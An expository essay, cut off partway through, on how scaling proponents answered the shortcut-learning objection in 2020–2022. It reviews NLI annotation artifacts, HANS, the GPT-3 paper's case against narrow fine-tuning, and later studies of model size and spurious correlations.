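# How scaling proponents answered the shortcut-learning objection, 2020–2022

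## The objection and the experiments behind it

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system passes a test by an easier route than the test's designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defined shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks" but fail under more demanding conditions, such as the real world. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare systems. In one of the paper's examples, a network labels ordinary photographs of cows correctly but fails on a cow at the beach, because most cows in its training pictures stood on grass and it had learned to detect the grass.

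Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found the same pattern in language processing. Systems with near-human scores on reasoning tests got much of their score by relying on stray words and surface resemblances. Sceptics took this as a reason to doubt that larger language models were progress towards understanding. Advocates of scaling, who expected neural networks to keep improving as they grew, answered between 2020 and 2022 in papers, blog posts and interviews. Following their answers requires knowing a few technical terms and three experiments that recur in the sceptics' papers.

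### Models, tasks and shortcuts

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions on a large, varied corpus. For example, a well-pretrained model rates "patient" as more likely than "of" to follow "The doctor was paid by the". OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) learned by predicting the next piece of text. Google's BERT (2018) learned mainly by filling in masked words.

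Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model's weights on labelled examples of a single task. For example, an engineer might fine-tune a model to classify film reviews by training it on ten thousand reviews marked "positive" or "negative". Prompting does not change the weights. The user states the task as text, such as an instruction to translate an English word into French, and takes the model's continuation as the answer. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called a prompt zero-shot if it held only an instruction, one-shot if it added one solved example, and few-shot if it added several, typically 10 to 100. Solved examples in a prompt are called demonstrations.

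Much of the evidence about shortcuts comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is labeled entailment because it follows from the premise. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is labeled contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is labeled neutral because it may or may not be true. The task appealed to researchers because they could recast many harder problems, such as question answering, as NLI.

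Suppose the people who write examples for an NLI dataset tend to produce contradictions by inserting "not". The result is a dataset artifact, an unintended pattern that gives away the label. It creates a spurious correlation between "not" and contradiction, a statistical link that holds in the training data but is not required by the task. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it encounters "not" has learned a shortcut. Many papers use these terms more loosely. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) called "spurious" and "shortcut" largely synonymous in the literature, though "spurious" tends to refer to faults in a dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model learns easily.

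An ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut, because it comes from the same source as the training data and carries the same artifacts. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes switched places. Shape, size or position could each distinguish stars from moons in the original data, and the network had relied on position. Exposing this shortcut required out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different source or pattern than the training set. A challenge set is a test set designed to expose one particular weakness.

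### Labels without premises

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reported the first large-scale sign of trouble in NLI. It examined the two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, whose makers had shown online crowd workers a premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one for each label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier, which treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The correct label depends on the premise, so a classifier that never sees it should be right only about a third of the time if the dataset is sound. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets, while always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

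To find the clues, they computed for each word and label the pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The value is positive when a word appears with a label more often than chance would predict. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" marked contradictions, as did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the source photographs showed dogs. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" marked entailment, and "because" or an adjective such as "sad" marked neutral hypotheses, whose writers had to add something plausible that the premise left open. The example about dogs in a field, from the guidelines that the SNLI workers read, already contains several of these patterns. Length was also a clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60%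 of entailed ones had 7 or fewer.

To test whether serious models exploit artifacts in the data, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and a hard part, which it had got wrong. They then ran three leading NLI models on both parts. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On the MultiNLI test set closest to its training data, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The researchers concluded that the field had overestimated its success. The drop supports this conclusion, but 72.7% is still about twice the accuracy of random guessing, on items where the most common cues point to the wrong answer. The models were therefore using something besides the hypothesis, but the experiment could not show whether they were making inferences or relying on another surface pattern.

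The finding has held up. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reported in parallel that a hypothesis-only model significantly beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) documents similar giveaways in NLI examples written by language models rather than crowd workers. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the words that most strongly signal contradiction to a hypothesis-only model are still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Such giveaways are hard to remove from a finished dataset because, as Gururangan and colleagues pointed out, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mainly in entailed and neutral examples,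 where it becomes a clue to those labels.

### An argument task and the word "not"

None of the three models in that study had been pretrained the way BERT was, so a richer knowledge of language might still make shortcuts unnecessary. Niven and Kao (2019) examined a case where BERT seemed to support this idea in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a system receives a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants (background assumptions that could link the reason to the claim), and must pick the warrant that fits. One item has the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "People can choose not to use Google". The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all of them do.

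In the competition that introduced the task, only one system had scored above 60%, where guessing would score 50%. BERT's best run reached 77%, compared with 79.8% for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao did not believe that a model could do this without knowing what a search engine or a monopoly is, so they looked for cues it could be using instead.

Niven and Kao described each cue with two numbers. Its coverage is the share of all items in which the cue appears in only one of the two warrants. Its productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is correct; with two options, anything above 50% is useful. The strongest single cue was "not", with 64% coverage and 61% productivity over the whole dataset. A system that chose the warrant with "not" wherever it could, and guessed elsewhere, would score about 57%, far below BERT's 77%. On the test portion,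 where the word's productivity was only 52%, it would do hardly better than chance. BERT must therefore have combined many weak cues. As evidence, when Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason, leaving no argument to understand, and trained BERT on the warrants alone, its best run still scored 71%. Adding back only the reason raised the peak to 75%, and adding back only the claim raised it to 73%. They summed these gains to account for all 77 points, but this arithmetic is loose because it combines the best results of separate runs.

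For their second test, Niven and Kao paired each item with a copy in which the claim was negated and the correct answer reversed. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is therefore right once and wrong once, so any rule that looks only at the warrants gets exactly half the answers right. They trained BERT on the original data and tested it on this balanced set. Its best run scored 53%, and its average was 50%. They concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

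The conclusion is hard to avoid for this task and these training data, but it is less clear how far it generalizes. The training set had only 1,210 items, so few that BERT failed to train at all in 5 of 20 runs. When Niven and Kao added negated items to the training data, accuracy rose above chance, which they attributed to other regularities linking claims to warrants, leaving the details to a later paper. They also called BERT "a very strong learner", because it relied less on "not" than simpler models did and had learned when to ignore it. They inferred that controls for such cues would matter more as models improved, since a more capable learner may find subtler shortcuts.

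### HANS

Both of those studies concerned telltale words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) asked whether models also relied on shortcuts based on sentence structure. They identified three rules that a model might learn from MultiNLI and wrote a challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), on which each rule fails half the time.

The broadest of the rules is the lexical overlap heuristic, under which a model answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Given the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", a model following this rule answers "entailment". That answer is wrong because the premise is in the passive voice. The actor paid the doctor, and it doesn't follow that the doctor paid anyone. The model would also answer "entailment" for the hypothesis "The actor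 paid the doctor", this time correctly. A test with only pairs of the second kind could not distinguish a model that parses the sentence from one that matches words.

The subsequence heuristic is a narrower version, which accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which contains "the actor danced" even though it was the doctor who danced. The constituent heuristic is narrower still and accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as the clause "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran."

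MultiNLI's training set favors these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, and many of the 261 contain a negation that a model could handle with another shortcut. For HANS, they wrote ten sentence templates per heuristic, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. They kept the sentences plausible and used verbs that are common in MultiNLI. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in such sentences. Random guessing therefore scores 50%.

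They then fine-tuned BERT and trained three older models on MultiNLI. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. Its accuracy on HANS depended almost entirely on which answer was correct:

| Heuristic | BERT's accuracy where the hypothesis follows | BERT's accuracy where it does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

BERT predicted "entailment" nearly every time. An average over both columns would hide this, because it would come out a little above 50% and look like guessing. On passive sentences like the one about the doctor, BERT scored 100% where the hypothesis followed and 0% where it did not. It did not apply the rules without exception, since it reached 39% on non-entailed sentences with "and" and about 50% on clauses under words such as "if" and "unless". The older models came closer to applying them every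 time, scoring less than 10% on most of the non-entailed cases.

Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI. They averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, well below the 92% that an earlier study had measured for the same population on MultiNLI, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers scored about the same on entailed pairs (75%) as on the rest (77%), so human difficulty with the sentences does not explain a split of 95% to 16%.

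The paper's attempt to find the cause may be its most important part for the later debate. McCoy and colleagues suspected the training data more than the network. Other research had found BERT good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subject from object, yet BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped the two. McCoy's team concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical information, but that MultiNLI provided too little signal for it to learn to use that information. To test this, they added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data, equal to about 8% of the original set, and retrained BERT. Its accuracy rose to 100% in every category.

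That result shows that the network could represent the distinctions, but not that it had learned the principle, since the new examples came from the same 30 templates as the test. When the researchers held some templates back from training, BERT handled some of the unseen ones but failed on others, scoring 0% on passive sentences of both kinds. On a separate set of comparative sentences, the extra training raised its accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

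HANS remained in use after newer models replaced the ones it was built for. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used it in one experiment to choose solved examples for prompts, so that the examples followed one of the misleading patterns. Some patterns, including the passive, lowered the accuracy of both models, GPT-3.5's more than GPT-4's, while others had little effect.

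### Three claims that sceptics ran together

By 2020, people routinely cited these experiments when arguing about where the field was heading. Their arguments mixed three claims that need different evidence.

One claim in the objection is that benchmark scores overstate ability. The experiments directly support this claim, which is about tests as much as models. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) cited work by Niven and Kao and by Gururangan and colleagues, among others, and warned that the appearance of progress "may rest on faulty foundations". Geirhos and colleagues similarly argued that researchers should not credit a machine with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result just as well.

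Another claim is that the models of the day relied on heuristics. This goes further than saying that a benchmark can be solved with heuristics, because a given model may not use them. The evidence is strong for BERT on HANS and on the argument task, but writers sometimes applied it too broadly. Geirhos and colleagues stated that pretraining of the kind behind BERT and GPT-2 "did not resolve the problem of shortcut learning", and cited Niven and Kao, who had tested BERT and two simpler models but not GPT-2.

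The strongest claim is that larger models of the same kind will always rely on heuristics, or at least will never understand. The psychologist Gary Marcus came close to it in *The Next Decade in AI* (February 2020). He quoted a team at Facebook on how leading models exploit "spurious statistical patterns", gave examples of GPT-2 losing track of simple situations, and argued that systems without detailed internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2". In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Bender and Koller began from the experiments by Niven and Kao and by McCoy and colleagues, then argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They defined meaning as the relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate. Such a system receives only the form, they argued, so it cannot learn the relation. They illustrated this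 with an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns to imitate one of the two correspondents, but cannot help when the other, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks.

Bender and Koller said their argument was theoretical, and it does not depend on HANS. A model could score 100% on HANS and still lack meaning in their sense. Nor do the experiments prove the prediction. McCoy and colleagues tested one pretrained model at one size, so their results cannot show how performance changes with scale. Niven and Kao did run BERT in two sizes. On the original task the larger version peaked at 77% and the smaller at 68.5%, but on the balanced set every model they tried scored at chance. The extra size raised the score without improving comprehension, which is suggestive, but this was one small comparison on one small dataset. A proper test would follow a task across many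 model sizes. The sceptics would have their strongest evidence if performance got worse as models grew, a pattern known as inverse scaling.

Some later work suggests that a tendency to rely on shortcuts is basic to how neural networks learn. Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets with two features, one more reliable and the other easier to extract from the input. Networks with nonlinear layers, which include all modern language models, relied on the easier feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more. But these experiments used small networks and image classifiers, each trained on a single narrow task, whereas the two sides disagreed about how the tendency affects models pretrained on a vast range of text.

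### The scaling hypothesis and three answers

The scaling hypothesis is the view that simple neural networks become steadily more general and more capable as model size, data and compute (the amount of calculation spent on training) all grow. The essayist Gwern Branwen set out a strong form of it in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. He argued that once researchers have an architecture they can enlarge and apply more or less uniformly, they need only train bigger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. The measurable part of the hypothesis concerns loss, the prediction error that training reduces, often given in bits per character of text. A model that gives the correct next character a probability of one half has a loss of one bit on that character; at one quarter, the loss is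 two bits. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and its loss continued the downward trend seen in smaller models. A person can accept this trend and still doubt the rest of the hypothesis. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* lists "Loss scaling will continue" as the first step in the enthusiasts' case, yet its author expected bigger models to be no smarter than GPT-3 in any important way.

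Advocates of scaling, and some researchers sympathetic to them, gave three main answers to the shortcut-learning objection:

- The failures belong to small or old models. BERT dates from 2018, and on this answer a result about BERT says little about its successors.
- Broad pretraining forces general solutions. Gwern argued that enough varied data pushes a network past its cheap tricks, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued along similar lines.
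- Prompting avoids the flaws of fine-tuning datasets. Brown and colleagues traced the risk of spurious correlations to large models fine-tuned on narrow data, a step that GPT-3 could do without.

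## The GPT-3 paper blames narrow fine-tuning data

The claim that prompting avoids the flaws of fine-tuning datasets comes from the introduction to the GPT-3 paper, which OpenAI released in May 2020. Brown and colleagues cited the sceptics' studies by Gururangan, by Niven and Kao, and by McCoy, accepted the results, and offered them as a reason to do without fine-tuning.

### The argument

Researchers in 2020 usually pretrained a model and then fine-tuned it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues gave three reasons for wanting to skip fine-tuning. First, it requires a new labelled dataset for every task. Second, people usually need only a short instruction or a couple of examples to learn a new task. Third, it risks teaching the model shortcuts, because the potential to exploit spurious correlations "grows with the expressiveness of the model and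 the narrowness of the training distribution".

Larger networks are more expressive, meaning they can represent a wider range of patterns. A training distribution is narrow when its examples resemble one another more than they resemble the cases the model will meet later, as when crowd workers write every hypothesis under the same instructions. A narrow dataset contains many patterns that hold nowhere else, and a more expressive model can learn more of them, including faint ones. The usual training method combines these risks, because researchers make a model large so that it can absorb a lot in pretraining, then fine-tune it on a narrow dataset. Brown and colleagues concluded that a fine-tuned model's benchmark score may exaggerate its real ability, even when the score matches a human's.

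The GPT-3 paper cites Gururangan's team and Niven and Kao as evidence of exaggerated scores. For poor performance outside the training distribution, it cites the HANS paper and *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind study that found its models "overfitting to the quirks of particular datasets", such as the question-answering set SQuAD. But none of the sceptics' three experiments included a prompted model, so they show that training on task data can go wrong, but not whether prompting goes any better.

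### The citation on model size

Brown and colleagues based the claim about size on *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which found that larger models do not necessarily generalize better. This was a minor finding of the paper, and they reported it accurately.

Hendrycks and colleagues took seven datasets and thirteen models, from simple word counters to BERT and RoBERTa, a Facebook model built like BERT but pretrained on more text. They trained each model on one source of text and tested it both on new examples from that source and on examples from a different one. The difference between the two scores is the generalization gap. These are some of their results for the two sizes of BERT, with the score on the familiar source first and the score on the unfamiliar source second:

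| Task | Trained on → tested on | BERT Base | BERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | Short expert reviews → long lay reviews | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 |
| Reading comprehension | CNN → Daily Mail | 53.2 → 46.7 | 67.2 → 59.8 |
| Sentence similarity | Headlines → other news sentences | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 |
| NLI (MultiNLI) | Telephone calls → letters | 81.4 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 |

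In three of the four rows, the larger model's score fell more when the source changed. In three of the four, it also scored higher on the unfamiliar source, because it started from a higher score. The gap therefore did not shrink with size, but these results don't come close to showing that size makes a model more prone to shortcuts. The comparison also stops at BERT Large, which has about 300 million weights, while GPT-3 has more than 500 times as many.

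The study mainly found that pretrained models held up far better than older ones when the data source changed, even though the pretrained models had all been fine-tuned on a single source. This counts against blaming narrow fine-tuning data. On one sentence-similarity test, an LSTM, an older type of network, lost more than 35 points on the new source, while RoBERTa gained slightly. RoBERTa was also more robust than BERT Large, and Hendrycks and colleagues pointed to its larger and more varied pretraining data as a likely cause.

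Testing a model on text from a new source also may not expose a shortcut. Crowd workers wrote MultiNLI's hypotheses about letters and telephone calls in the same way, so a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction would do equally well on both. Gururangan's classifier, which saw only the hypotheses, scored almost the same on MultiNLI's two test sets. The steady MultiNLI scores in the table are therefore compatible with heavy reliance on artifacts.

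### What prompting was supposed to fix

In their methods section, Brown and colleagues compared ways of giving a model a task. They wrote that fine-tuning produces the best benchmark scores but needs a large dataset for each task, may generalize poorly, and may lead the model to rely on spurious features, which would make comparisons with human scores unfair. Few-shot prompting, they wrote, needs little task-specific data and has a "reduced potential to learn an overly narrow distribution", but its results had so far been much worse than those of the best fine-tuned models.

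The risk is only reduced, because demonstrations can carry artifacts too. For SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, the team drew 32 demonstrations per task at random from the same training sets that other researchers used for fine-tuning. The small number offers protection because 32 examples are too few to reliably distinguish a cue as weak as Niven and Kao's "not", which was right 61% of the time, from a coin toss. A cue that worked nearly every time would still be easy to spot.

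Zero-shot prompting removes even this source. Brown and colleagues credited it with avoiding such correlations, except those that occur "very broadly" in the pretraining text. They mention this exception only in a parenthesis, but it moves the problem from the fine-tuning set to the pretraining corpus, where some shortcuts probably do hold broadly. In ordinary prose, a sentence that repeats the words of an earlier one usually agrees with it, so a model could learn something like the lexical overlap heuristic without training on MultiNLI.

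The GPT-3 paper documents a broad correlation between occupation and gender. Brown and colleagues gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and found that a male word was the likelier continuation for 83% of them. They summed up the pattern as "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases". The correlation helps a model predict web text but misleads it when it has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. On Winogender, which tests this, the full GPT-3 scored 64%, the best of the eight sizes they trained. It was also the only size that did better with female pronouns than with male ones when the pronoun referred to the person with the named occupation (82% against 77%). The team took this as preliminary evidence that larger models are more robust where bias can cause errors. This small result runs against the introduction's warning about expressive models.

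A broad corpus can also inflate scores by containing the test. The team searched the training data for the Winograd schemas, a set of 273 pronoun puzzles, and found 132 of them, though in a different format from the one in the prompts. The model did only 2.6% worse on the puzzles the search had not flagged, so the effect was probably small. Still, a researcher who gives up fine-tuning to avoid inflated scores has to check the training data for test questions instead.

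### An argument without an experiment

Brown and colleagues offered no direct test of their claim. They did not fine-tune GPT-3, which they called a promising direction for future work, so they could not compare a fine-tuned and a prompted version of the same model. They did not run HANS, a hypothesis-only check or Niven and Kao's balanced argument set. (Nvidia and Microsoft later gave HANS to a larger prompted model.)

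The NLI results that Brown and colleagues did report were weak. On RTE, a two-way NLI task, few-shot GPT-3 scored 69.0%, against 71.7% for a fine-tuned BERT Large and 92.5% for the best fine-tuned system. On CB, another NLI task, it scored 75.6% against BERT Large's 83.6%. On ANLI, whose makers searched for questions that models got wrong, every smaller version of GPT-3 scored at chance, and the full model did clearly better only in the last of three rounds. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 did badly whenever it had to compare two pieces of text, and suggested that reading only from left to right might be part of the reason. The sceptics had asked whether good NLI scores came from inference or from shortcuts, and these results did almost nothing to answer that, because GPT-3's NLI scores were not yet good.

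The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, writing in the days after the GPT-3 paper came out, found its few-shot results unimpressive. In the blogger's experience, a few days spent preparing a labelled dataset beat anything achievable without one, and Nostalgebraist expected fine-tuning to keep beating few-shot prompting by a large margin on most tasks. If Brown and colleagues were right, though, part of that margin came from fine-tuned models exploiting artifacts in the data, not from greater ability at the task. Only a test with the artifacts removed could measure that part. Without one, scaling proponents could use the argument about spurious correlations to excuse almost any low few-shot score.

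### Does size make shortcuts worse?

The argument also conflicts with another answer from advocates of scaling, that the failures are limited to small models. If BERT relied on word overlap because it was small, a larger model fine-tuned on the same data should rely on it less. But if the potential for spurious correlations grows with expressiveness, the larger model should be at greater risk. GPT-3's results could not show which explanation was right, because GPT-3 was much larger than BERT and also had not been fine-tuned. To separate the two explanations, researchers had to vary size and fine-tuning independently.

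The best support for the idea that size is a risk came out in the same month as the GPT-3 paper. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained image classifiers of different sizes to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Most of the blond people were women, so a classifier could use gender as a shortcut. The researchers gave extra weight to rare groups such as blond men during training, then measured the error rate in whichever group each classifier handled worst. The smallest network had a worst-group error rate of 25.6%. As the network grew, average accuracy improved, but worst-group error rose above 60%.

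Sagawa and colleagues argue that a small network cannot memorize the exceptions, so it has to find a feature that works for everyone. A large network can memorize the few blond men it has seen and use gender to predict hair color for everyone else. In their simulations, size did harm only when the misleading pattern covered a large enough majority of the training data and was informative enough compared with the real signal. When they balanced the groups, the large models did best. This is very close to Brown and colleagues' claim that model size and narrow training data each make the other more harmful.

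The warning does not easily apply to BERT, however. Larger size did harm only with the extra weighting. Under ordinary training, which the HANS experiment used, the image classifiers did badly on the worst group at every size. Later experiments that started from pretrained models also gave evidence against the warning. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that under ordinary training larger models almost never did worse on the worst group, and that larger pretrained models did better on MultiNLI and a set of bird photographs.

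The most direct evidence concerns HANS itself. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned models of two sizes on the same MultiNLI data and tested them on the part of HANS that targets lexical overlap. On the items where the heuristic gives the wrong answer, the models scored as follows:

| Model | After one pass through the data | After six passes |
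|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 3.6% | 43.5% |
| BERT Large | 27.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa Base | 9.7% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa Large | 81.4% | 92.4% |

The two sizes of each model differed by only one or two points on MultiNLI's own validation set, so an ordinary benchmark would have hidden nearly all of this improvement. Although the data were equally narrow for every model, the larger ones relied on the shortcut much less, which is the opposite of what the argument about expressiveness implies. Bandel and colleagues suggested that larger pretrained models are better at learning from rare examples, such as the few in MultiNLI that contradict the heuristic. In support, they showed that larger models predicted unusual sentences 15–33% better than smaller ones, but common sentences only 4–8% better.

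The benefit of a larger model varied by task. On a similar test for paraphrases, increasing RoBERTa's size raised its score on the misleading items only from 21.9% to 23.9% after six passes through the training data. For the shortcut that mattered most in this debate, the evidence still favors the explanation that the models were too small.

### Does fine-tuning on narrow data cause them?

The other half of the argument has stronger support. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested a prompted RoBERTa Large model before and after fine-tuning it on 512 examples per label. They turned each NLI item into a fill-in-the-blank sentence, with the premise as a question, then a gap, then the hypothesis. If the model's most likely word for the gap was "yes", they counted the answer as entailment.

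Fine-tuning raised the model's score on MultiNLI from 51.1% to 84.3% but lowered its score on HANS from 62.6% to 54.8%. On the lexical overlap items, its accuracy fell below 10% where the hypothesis does not follow and reached 100% where it does. McCoy's team had found the same pattern in BERT. The researchers saw similar declines on challenge sets for another NLI dataset and for duplicate questions. When they added a penalty for moving the weights far from their pretrained values, the model kept most of its gain on MultiNLI (82.7%) and most of its original HANS score (60.2%). This suggests that the model had useful knowledge before fine-tuning and lost access to some of it.

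Brown and colleagues had predicted almost exactly this result, and it appeared in a model about one five-hundredth the size of GPT-3. But 62.6% on HANS is only moderately better than guessing, so the prompted model was less biased towards the heuristic but still not good at the task.

The two studies seem to contradict each other, since RoBERTa Large fine-tuned on MultiNLI adopted the overlap heuristic in one and largely avoided it in the other. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. By McCoy's count, only 261 of MultiNLI's roughly 392,000 training examples contradict the heuristic. A random sample of 1,536, the size that Utama and colleagues used, would contain about one, which gives even a model that is good at learning from rare cases almost nothing to learn from. Utama and colleagues also found that the heuristic grew stronger as they went from 16 examples per label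 to 512, so the trend must reverse somewhere beyond 512. On this evidence, "narrow" should mean a shortage of counterexamples, and a larger model needs fewer of them.

### Newer models and post-training

Today's language models go through a lot of post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, including fine-tuning on instructions and on people's preferences between answers. Two 2025 studies examined whether models much larger than BERT still learn spurious correlations at this stage.

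In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models from the OLMo-2 family with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights. The 21,606 training examples stated facts from Wikipedia, and each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern. Facts about countries, for instance, always took a form like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The researchers then changed the words but kept the pattern, rephrased the sentence, or put a fact into the pattern used for another kind of fact. The scores below are the share of correct completions for the instruction-tuned versions.

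| Size | Original pattern and words | Same pattern, opposite meaning | Rephrased | Another fact's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The models were largely insensitive to whether the sentence affirmed or denied a connection, and they did much worse when the pattern was replaced with one from another kind of fact. Larger models handled rephrasing better, but not the borrowed patterns. Shaib and colleagues concluded that neither size nor instruction tuning solves the problem.

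The study's design makes this result less damning than it looks. The researchers deliberately wrote every sentence as a vague association, so the model could work out which fact to supply only from the sentence's pattern. In training, one pattern was used only for what kind of thing something is. When the researchers put Catalonia into that pattern, the model answered "province", which they marked wrong because they wanted "Spain". Given its training, "province" was a reasonable answer. The model's insensitivity to opposite meanings is better evidence of a shortcut, but the study has no comparison group trained on the same facts in mixed patterns, which would show how much of the effect comes from narrow training data.

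The team also looked for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned. On a sentiment task with the wording changed to synonyms, OLMo-2 7B scored 0.85 on familiar prompt templates and 0.48 on unfamiliar ones, while GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. But the team counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording and as unfamiliar otherwise, so this sorting alone would produce some drop. They also called the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm what data OpenAI had trained it on.

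In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI varied narrowness directly. They trained Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights on nine flawed datasets, with the flaw in either 10% or 90% of the examples. They used three methods, producing 162 trained models: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, DPO (which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer) and KTO (which trains on single answers marked good or bad). Three of the flaws were forms of narrowness. In one, the "correct" answer to a question about a document was always that there was no answer. In another, the answers to arithmetic problems were always between 1 and 5. In the third, correct responses to writing instructions used a vocabulary of three words. The table gives average accuracy on broader test data when 10% and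 90% of the examples were narrow.

| Narrow data | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no answer" | 0.465 → 0.108 | 0.309 → 0.284 | 0.307 → 0.200 |
| Arithmetic answers from 1 to 5 | 0.538 → 0.643 | 0.787 → 0.779 | 0.800 → 0.751 |
| Three-word vocabulary | 0.385 → 0.329 | 0.401 → 0.371 | 0.384 → 0.399 |

Narrow data did great harm in one case and little in most, and in another case accuracy rose by ten points. The extremes have plausible explanations. A model that learns from data in which nine answers in ten are "no answer" will give that reply too often. In the arithmetic set, the researchers brought answers into a narrow range by adding a step, such as dividing the result by 20. A model still had to work through the whole problem, so it had little to gain from a shortcut.

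Larger models were not consistently more robust. On the "no answer" data, the 70-billion-parameter model fell to 0.070 after supervised fine-tuning, below the 3-billion model's 0.122. With KTO, the 70-billion model fell only from 0.341 to 0.312, while the 8-billion model fell from 0.297 to 0.069. Shuieh and colleagues thought larger models might be more robust overall but called the evidence inconclusive.

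Both studies support a limited version of the claim about narrow data. Such data can still mislead models many times the size of BERT, but how much depends on whether it gives the model an easier way to reach the answer. Neither study supports a general rule that larger models are at greater risk. The studies also didn't compare fine-tuned models with prompted ones on the same task, so the clearest support for the remedy Brown and colleagues proposed comes from the RoBERTa experiment.

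## Gwern and Sutskever argue that broad training forces general solutions

If narrow training data leads a model to learn shortcuts, broader data might prevent this. The GPT-3 paper claimed only that prompting carries less risk than fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. Gwern went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, arguing that a large enough network, trained long enough on varied enough text, ends up learning general rules because nothing simpler predicts the text as well. Applied to HANS, the argument would be that BERT matched words because learning anything harder would have helped it little on a few hundred thousand NLI examples.

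### Why superficial rules should lose

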